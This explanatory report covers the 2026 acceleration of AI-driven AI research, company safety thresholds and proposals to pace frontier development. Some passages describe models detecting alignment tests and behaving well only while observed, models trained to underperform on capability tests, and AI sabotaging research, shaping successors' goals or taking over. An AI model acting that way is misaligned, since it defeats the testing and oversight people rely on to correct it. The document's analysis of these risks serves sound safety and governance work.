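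Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback fades, a pace he says "we can't handle."

### Few forecasters expected it

In August 2026, while METR's staff were at Anthropic, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had shortened their timelines only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. METR's estimate implied that it would, which is about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the forecasters' scenario of rapid AI progress.

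The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The forecasters then moved their dates much earlier. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029 at 50%. A company would choose such a system, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

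Several of their methods give similar dates without assuming further acceleration. If Anthropic's recent rate of progress continues, a superhuman AI researcher is likely by the end of 2027. Extending the company's figures on how much research it delegates to AI gives late 2027, and extending the speedups reported by its staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, which includes feedback from automation, gives a median of February 2027 if AI is now speeding up progress 1.7 times. The date moves later if the model also has to match a speedup of only 1.2 times in May.

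Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The group is also still unsure why its earlier model was wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about dates from the new one. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

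Mowshowitz also denies that the acceleration came without warning. AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and about six weeks before METR's report, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. But there were also good reasons for doubt, because Anthropic's April estimate of a steeper trend depended on very few models, and Opus 4.7 then fell almost back to the old trend line.

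METR dates the faster growth from October 2025 and published its estimate thirteen months later, in November 2026. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI made as much progress in those thirteen months as it would previously have made in nearly 25. A government that waited for an outside assessment before acting would have started only after that progress had happened.

### Oversight at the new pace

Benchmark scores, lines of code and reported speedups don't show whether Anthropic's staff understand and control their research as well at 1.9 times the old pace as they did before. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would at least have shown whether safety work was getting a smaller share. Anthropic dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

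METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So by METR's account, even if AI research had accelerated greatly, Anthropic's models were not yet very dangerous. This is consistent with the speed thesis, which is about whether people will be ready for the models that come next.

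Alignment tests, one tool for overseeing those models, are already becoming less reliable. In a November 2026 note from METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that recognizes an alignment test could behave well only while people are checking. This problem comes from the models' capabilities and would exist at any pace, but at 1.9 times the old pace, testers have about half as long to build more realistic tests before the next gain of the same size.

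## Do companies' safety thresholds measure speed or size?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds for AI-driven research differently. Some of their criteria concern the rate of progress, and others the size of a step, a level of ability or how much of the research AI does. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of AI progress, but METR's estimate of 1.9 times is too uncertain to show whether the company has reached that point.

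### Anthropic's doubling rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since July 8 has a threshold for automated research. The company crosses it if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automation.

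For the second, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities rise twice as fast as they would have without significant help from AI. That pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Finally, it must be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

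Doubling the rate means one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, because training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

Anthropic's August report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the doubling as a "potential early warning" rather than evidence that the danger has arrived. The company most fears a year in which effective compute grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold. If ninefold growth is normal, that would be 3.1 to 10.5 years of ordinary progress in one year (log 1,000 / log 9 and log 10^10 / log 9). The early warning is therefore not far below the low end of what the company fears.

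### From added compute to pace

Anthropic's earlier triggers limited how far its models could advance between tests. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, required the company to retest its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months of improvements made after the main training run. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the three months to six, saying the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

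The two triggers respond differently to faster progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months (12 × log 4 / log 9). At twice that pace, the compute trigger requires a test every 3.8 months, so it still allows the same amount of progress between tests. A six-month timer allows twice as much, because six months then bring as much progress as 12 did at the original pace. With both in place, the timer runs out first until progress exceeds about 1.26 times the original pace, after which the compute trigger comes first.

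These triggers only determined when to test. Whether a model needed better safeguards depended on how capable it was. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the safeguards for that threshold were already in place.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the automation threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It would cross the speed threshold if it dramatically accelerated the growth of effective compute.

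In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Semafor reports that the company dropped a pledge to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

The current policy still has a criterion based on step size, but meeting it only requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis. The company must do so when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analyzed. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no number for "significantly."

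### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, called High and Critical. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research.

OpenAI gives two signs of recursive AI improvement. The early sign is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The late sign is that, for several months, each new generation of models takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. If "several" means three, capabilities would advance as much as they would have in 15 months at the 2024 pace before the late sign was complete.

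In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis for its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from the same month, argues that OpenAI has not explained how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

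Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The word "substantially" leaves more room for judgment than Anthropic's factor of two or OpenAI's factor of five.

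Google DeepMind's April 2026 update to the framework kept critical levels for AI research but combined that subject with misalignment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The update also added "tracked capability levels", including one for a model's stealth and awareness of its situation.

| Company | Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 onward | Four times the effective compute since the last test | Step size |
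| Anthropic, 2023 onward | Three months of post-training improvements, later six | Time between tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI can do all of an entry-level researcher's work | Degree of automation |
| Anthropic, current | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Rate |
| Anthropic, current | AI can replace the whole research staff | Degree of automation |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as a mid-career assistant for each researcher | Level |
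| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist | Level |
| OpenAI, Critical | A model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Rate |
| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Rate |
| Google DeepMind | AI can replace any team working on AI | Degree of automation |

All three companies now have a criterion based on speed. None of them uses the size of a step to decide when AI-driven research calls for stronger safeguards.

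### Three courses and two triggers

The first example had three courses that each gained 24 old-pace months. Suppose a rate trigger goes off at twice the old pace, and a step-size trigger goes off when a model is more than 7.6 old-pace months ahead of the last one tested. The 7.6 months correspond to Anthropic's old fourfold limit. The last row adds a developer that moves at the fast pace but tests only every three months.

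| Course | Pace | Step (old-pace months) | Rate trigger | Step-size trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 3 | No | No |
| Fast | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| Single leap | 1 on average | 24 | No | Yes |
| Fast, tested every three months | 4 | 12 | Yes | Yes |

The rate trigger misses the single leap, while the step-size trigger misses rapid progress in small steps, which leaves people a quarter of the usual time to fix the problems they find in each model. The developer in the last row could also avoid the step-size trigger by testing every three weeks, but this wouldn't give anyone more time to fix problems.

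The steady course sets off neither trigger, although it ends at the same level as the others. If the danger begins after 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace, the company would need a threshold based on level to stop there. OpenAI's fivefold criterion would miss even the fast course, unless one of the models also qualified as a superhuman research scientist.

The step-size trigger may also go off too late. If capability climbs evenly during the single leap, a company that tracks effective compute could stop to test after 7.6 months. But if a breakthrough comes in the last month, the trigger goes off only once the new model exists. The monthly rate would also jump then, though a company that averages its rate over several models would have only one new model to measure.

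A rate trigger also takes time to work. If the company on the fast course needs three new models before it trusts its estimate of the rate, it will wait a little over two months and in that time make as much progress as it would have made in 9 months at the old pace. If it waits for a report that comes out every six months, it may make the full 24 months' worth of progress before the report appears.

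### The doubling rule in use

METR's response to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why automation is not enough as a measure. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because AI could speed up AI research substantially well before it could do all of it.

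In April, most of Anthropic's estimated range for its new trend was above a doubling, but the company credited the gains to human research and judged that it had not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on July 15. It estimated the speedup at less than a factor of two, although SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was less confident than before that it was still below the threshold.

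The August report also included a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's research staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave the models internal problems that people had already solved and checked how often the models found the underlying cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

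Model 2 had therefore covered more than a third of the distance from Mythos 5 to full replacement. On Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. A trigger based on step size might be met on one measure but not the other. Mowshowitz suspects the index understates Model 2, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and may not have trained it broadly in general skills.

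In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, as Cotra reports. The same week, METR reported that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Based on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thinks the company has crossed it.

These judgments differ less than they seem, because the estimates are close to two and very uncertain. Brinsa writes that METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description of the July figure than "less than two". "Less than two" answers whether the company has crossed the line, but it could mean 1.1 or 1.97.

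### Baselines and causes

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold also depends on what its progress is compared with. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest pace over three generations was 20% faster than that average, twice the average would be only 1.67 times the fastest pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

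The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. The threshold is therefore

pace needed = 2 × the larger of (pace expected without AI, fastest sustained earlier pace)

The table sets the fastest earlier pace at 1 and treats METR's baseline as equal to it. The last row uses METR's estimates that the pace has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Under those estimates, the pace without AI would have been 1.2.

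| Situation | Pace without AI's help | Actual pace | Pace needed | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| AI triples a pace that would have halved | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| More computing power doubles the pace | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| METR's central estimates | 1.2 | 2 | 2.4 | No |

On this strict reading, METR's central estimates put Anthropic somewhat short of the threshold, though crossing it is plausible because METR would not be surprised by a pace of three. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, so the company can't confidently say what the pace would be without AI either.

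When Anthropic revised the policy in July, it decided that it would not have crossed the threshold in the second row's case, where AI is speeding up research dramatically but overall progress is steady or slowing. It reasoned that other factors might keep canceling out AI's help, so progress might never take off. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define.

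If the speed thesis is right, the third row is more troubling, because people get half as much warning whatever the cause. Anthropic's threshold is based on speed, but it is meant to predict further acceleration. Progress too fast for people to follow would not by itself trigger it.

### The delay in measuring a rate

METR's public review came out 113 days after July 15, the date that Anthropic's August report covers. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI advanced as much in that time as it used to in about 7 months. That is nearly as much progress as the fourfold increase in effective compute that used to require a new round of tests.

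Some of the delay comes from the measurement. The old trend on Anthropic's index rises 13.6 points a year, so six months of progress at twice that pace would put a model 6.8 points above the old trend line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line in April, but Opus 4.7, which followed it, was almost back on the line. About five months of doubled progress could therefore look much like one unusually good model.

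A company can sometimes recognize a capability level faster. OpenAI concluded from test results and the views of experts that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and it announced this the next day. But researchers had to build those tests beforehand, and OpenAI did not conclude that the capabilities were present.

Anthropic could reduce the delay by acting on forecasts, because its threshold covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A company that tells investors it may be about to meet the threshold is already close to expecting that it will. The policy doesn't specify how confident the company has to be or how far ahead it should look.

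### What Anthropic must do after crossing

Crossing the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to pause or slow down. The company plans to have these measures in place by then:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-equipped attackers
- complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for security threats, worrying behavior by staff or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles
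- systematic tests of its models' alignment, including study of what happens inside them
- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its public reward program combined
- public risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the obligation as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets rather than hard commitments. The company had launched the security projects by April. Mowshowitz thinks it is not close to completing the whole list, and that doing so would not be enough.

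The policy also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue strongly that no user, thief or insider, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic won't commit to meeting that standard on its own, because it thinks careless companies could overtake a careful one that stopped.

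Anthropic has promised to delay development in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that its own model is safe. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will wait until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Either condition may be hard to show, because several companies are close in capability and publish little about their safeguards.

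OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper. Once a model reaches Critical, the company requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But according to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, the company has not defined which safeguards would be good enough.

### Who decides

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, co-founder Sam McCandlish, make the final decisions on risk reports and on what the company does about them. Brinsa reports that after METR's assessment came out, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much."

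The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, receive each report after the two executives approve it. They must approve it too only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is also risky. The trust can also ask for an outside review. Mowshowitz notes that by August it had not done so for the risk report.

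Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when the company has crossed the automated-research threshold and removed so much from its public report that readers can't judge the risk. But Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, so the policy doesn't guarantee an outside check where it would matter most, on whether the company is right to say it remains below. METR could examine that question in 2026 because Anthropic invited it to.

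The company can also change the threshold, with the board's approval and after consulting the trust. It revised the definition in April and again in July, a week before the date the August report covers. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite or ignore a threshold that it crosses in a way that seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger even if they have not technically crossed a threshold. Both responses might be sensible at the time, but the safeguards would then depend on the executives' judgment rather than the rule.

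Outsiders have even less of a role at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. Outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but according to the critique, none tested it for self-improvement. Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment and has limited accountability to outsiders, according to the analysis of its update.

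Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organizations the same kind of access as its own risk staff. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research done by AI. Outsiders could then learn sooner that progress has sped up, but under the current policy the two executives would still decide how to respond.

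## Could AI progress be held to a speed limit?

Executives can revise their own company's thresholds, and no company can set the pace for its rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of the whole field. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves, rather than halting its development.

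The signers argued that automated research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that people may need to buy time, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all the companies slowed down, but each gains by racing ahead. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once and let outsiders check who is complying.

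The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count in which signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so the statement is weak evidence of what most employees think. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, though OpenAI expects pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future."

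In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to work together and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in his September essay. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second step needs government support because the law restricts some kinds of cooperation between competitors.

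On November 30, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation. They cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

The speed limit Lifland quotes would require a company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could increase it substantially. These terms would not stop the company from selling the model or using it for safety research during the wait.

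Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, AI companies have used models to write code that filters training data, which worries nobody. He wants a principled line between such routine uses and full recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic set itself a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference between 14 and 60 days to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's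 internal systems.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would give the government the broader power to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At 1.9 times the old pace, AI would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in 34 months.

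### Different meanings of pacing

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) divides the proposals into three types. Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that companies put into AI development. Safety gates require a company to meet a safety standard before it goes further. Speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. Leicht thinks governments should prepare all three and use them in sequence.

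Leicht also distinguishes pacing from safety law. A company can pass every safety test and still move too fast for everyone else, and a speed limit can give people time to react without setting any safety standard.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling *when* developers build AI above a specified level of capability. A law could slow development for a time without pacing it in this sense. Suppose a law holds companies to the old pace for a year, and they then catch up completely before reaching a dangerous level. The dangerous AI would arrive on the same date as it would have without the law, so by the group's definition the law would have achieved nothing.

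The waiting period that Amodei calls a speed limit restricts which AI a company may use for research, but it doesn't cap the resulting progress.

### Waiting periods

A wait keeps AI-driven research a fixed time behind the newest model. If progress is steady,

capability held back = rate of progress × length of the wait

A wait of fixed length holds back more capability when progress is faster. At 1.9 times the old pace, a 60-day wait holds back gains that would have taken 3.7 months at the old pace, and a 14-day wait holds back 0.9 months' worth. At four times the old pace, the figures are 7.9 and 1.8 months. A wait also slows the feedback loop proportionally more when each cycle is short. Adding 60 days to a six-month cycle makes it a third longer, but adding them to a one-month cycle nearly triples it.

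The estimated delays are still modest because research continues with the previous model. The table combines Lifland's estimates with Gould and Bostock's estimates of the delay to superintelligence, from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
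|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Amodei hoped that pacing would give people an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities even less, by only two or three days, because other research continues. All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's models, so they don't confirm one another. The group's August model also badly underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

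The 60-day estimates also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's version applies only to "significantly" more capable models. If a regulator took this to mean a gain that would have taken 3 months at the old pace, a company could release a series of upgrades worth 2 months each and never wait. It could also declare training finished early, start the wait, and keep improving the model during it. A good law would measure the combined gain since the last wait and restart the wait after major changes.

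Unreleased models are less of a problem, since the wait applies to what a company does internally. Deciding which work the wait covers is harder. During the wait, a company might use its new model to fix security flaws or study alignment, and in doing so learn something that also makes training more efficient. Auditors would need records of which model did which work, and would have to judge what the work was for. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, but it would drop exceptions for safety research if those exceptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

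The group suggests a stricter rule that would allow companies to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. If progress were 1.9 times as fast as before, nine-month-old models would be behind the frontier by the amount of progress that used to take 17 months. The public would probably get to use each model before it contributed to AI research. The rule would also delay the point at which AI could sabotage the research or train the next model to share its goals.

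A wait helps only if people use the time to look for problems. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's staff decided to stop 68 days after the first sign of a problem, so a 14-day wait would have ended long before they understood what was happening.

### Limits on computing power for research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that a company may use to improve capabilities. Their illustrative company starts out using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. They doubt that this would be enough and propose using the year to put a more durable policy in place.

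Cutting the share of the company's computing power that goes to capabilities research from 64% to 15% reduces the computing power for that research 4.3-fold. But the company's total computing power keeps growing. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI capacity, capabilities research will have as much computing power after about 15 months as it had before the cap (log 4.3 / log 3.3 = 1.22 years). The government would have to keep lowering the percentage to prevent research from speeding up again.

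A cap covers unreleased models automatically, because training them also uses computing power. Companies could still try to get around it, for example by paying another firm to generate training data and counting the work as service to a customer, or by training on records of what customers did with their models. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he also finds them fairly easy to game.

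To verify compliance, Larsen and Dean want each company to log all the work done on its chips, sort it into categories and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the figures. Chips that are switched off or idle would have their own category. Any work that improves capabilities would count toward the cap, even if it also improved safety.

That rule makes research harder to disguise, but it could discourage some of the most useful safety work. The AI Futures Project prefers to reserve computing power for safety research and make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company could still use that computing power to advance capabilities, but it would pay for all of the work and share the benefits with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to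 its real models.

A fixed percentage would also put most of the delay at fairly low levels of capability, according to the AI Futures Project. A delay would be more useful later, when mistakes would be more dangerous and AI could help more with safety research.

### Limits on measured capability

A government could instead limit how fast companies' scores rise on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would limit the rate of progress most directly, and nobody would have to work out whether AI, people or extra chips caused the gain.

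A speed limit would be hard to obey because developers can't control exactly how capable a model will be. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, brought as much progress in two months as the old pace would have brought in about six. Under a strict limit, Anthropic would have had to wait another four months to use it. If the law also banned creating such a model that early, Anthropic would have broken it by the time training finished. Testing partly trained versions would help companies stop in time.

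Averaging scores over a year would avoid punishing a company for one unusually good model. But it would also let a company make no progress for 11 months and then gain a year's worth at once, unless the rule also limited the size of each step.

The regulator would need to test internal models, since a company could otherwise comply by not releasing its best one. Companies might also train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks, which may reveal hidden ability. They could also use AI to search the company's research for signs of such training. But models already score close to the maximum on many existing tests, and they increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

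Another version of the limit would set the earliest date at which companies may reach each level of capability. Suppose a company must wait two years to reach the level that 24 months of progress at the old pace would bring. Its average rate over those two years can't exceed the old pace, but it could still jump from 6 months' worth of progress to 24 on the last day. Setting a date for every 3 months' worth of progress would prevent that.

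Fixed dates let security firms and legislatures know how long they have to prepare. But the dates might be much too early if alignment research goes badly, or needlessly late if it goes well. A regulator could revise them, although companies would then have a reason to lobby for earlier ones.

### Limits on risk

The AI Futures Project's ideal system would limit danger directly. Outside experts with access to each company would estimate how likely that company was to cause a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum allowed probability. A company could move quickly when it had strong evidence of safety and would have to slow down when it didn't.

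As an example, the group suggests a risk limit of 1% per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42% (1 − 0.99^54). American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group calls its own figure enormously high, but in its illustrative example, the assessors put the risk of an AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed.

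Nobody can measure these probabilities well. Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power would be harder to abuse because it applies the same numerical standard to everyone. In December, Lifland preferred such limits to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose capabilities get ahead of their safeguards. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies could put development speed limits in their own safety policies and ask a responsible outsider to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

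### Would rivals get ahead?

If only one company slows down, its competitors may overtake it. A law covering every American company would solve that problem within the United States, but it wouldn't slow foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead of China. Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait could push back the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, which might use up most or all of a four-month lead.

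However, China might slow down too, because some of its progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods that American companies discovered. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. American companies are also vulnerable to theft by foreign governments. If they spent the extra time on security, they might have a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrive.

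Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of AI chips to China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and has room for reasonable precautions. But Lifland thinks people need many years to make the risk very small, and no American lead is nearly that long. On that view, a domestic limit can only provide time to negotiate an international one.

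In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help each government respond to accidents, but it wouldn't limit either country's pace. An agreement to limit the pace would be harder to verify than a limit on companies, because a government is better able to hide chips, tamper with its own data centers and resist inspections. The AI Futures Project wants engineers to start developing devices that monitor connections between chips, so that each country could check how the other was using them.

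### Who would pay for a delay?

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, some people will die during a delay who would otherwise have been cured. A two-month delay would lead to far fewer of these deaths than the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario. Either delay might save many more people by preventing a catastrophe, but whether it would depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the delay would lower that risk, and people disagree about both.

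Pacing also doesn't have to take away the AI that people already use. In Larsen and Dean's example, shifting computing power out of research raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Hospitals and scientists might get more use out of current models while they wait longer for better ones.

Established companies could profit from a speed limit, because they would earn money from existing models while facing less pressure to pay for new ones. Small competitors might struggle with the cost of auditors. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg attracted interest in input limits by suggesting that Meta might move computing power from research to products. Cynics could reply that Meta is better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs, so it would give up less than its rivals.

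How much a speed limit would help the leading companies depends on its design. Amodei's waiting period mostly restricts companies at the frontier, so it would let those behind catch up. Limiting research to the same percentage of each company's computing would preserve the advantage of whoever owned the most chips. Rules that applied only to companies above a certain size would protect small ones, as long as large companies couldn't move their research into small subsidiaries.

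### Could a slowdown lead to a larger jump?

The AI Futures Project warns that computing power not used for capabilities research could become "dry tinder" and allow a very fast takeoff once an international agreement collapsed. Companies would keep buying chips during the slowdown and could then use them all at once.

Suppose, as in Anthropic's example, that chips and algorithms normally contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, so that each adds 6 old-pace months of progress a year. A government forbids companies to train more capable models, but they keep buying chips at the usual rate. When the ban ends, the next model includes the usual step of 3 old-pace months plus the progress accumulated during the ban. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that safeguards fail once per 12 old-pace months on average.

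| Length of the ban | What keeps improving | Size of the next step (old-pace months) | Chance that two or more safeguards fail at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | Everything | 3 | 3% |
| 1 year | Chips only | 9 | 17% |
| 1 year | Chips and algorithms | 15 | 36% |
| 2 years | Chips only | 15 | 36% |
| 2 years | Chips and algorithms | 27 | 66% |

A one-year ban that does not restrict algorithm research therefore makes the step to the next model five times as large. The ban still delays that model, and researchers can use the year to strengthen its safeguards, but they have to prepare for a model much further beyond anything they have tested.

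The extra chips could also make later progress faster. Suppose a dangerous stretch of progress would take 12 months at today's research speed. If companies have three times as many chips after a year's pause, and computing power and labor matter equally, research runs about 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 3) and the stretch takes about 7 months. If AI does all the research, the extra chips also run three times as many AI researchers, and the stretch could take only 4 months. The pause would still delay the end of the stretch by 7 months in the first case and 4 in the second, but people would have much less time to study the models during it.

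Even if a company limited research to 15% of its computing power under a cap and used the rest to serve customers, it could move research back to 64% as soon as the cap ended, giving its researchers 4.3 times as much computing power almost overnight.

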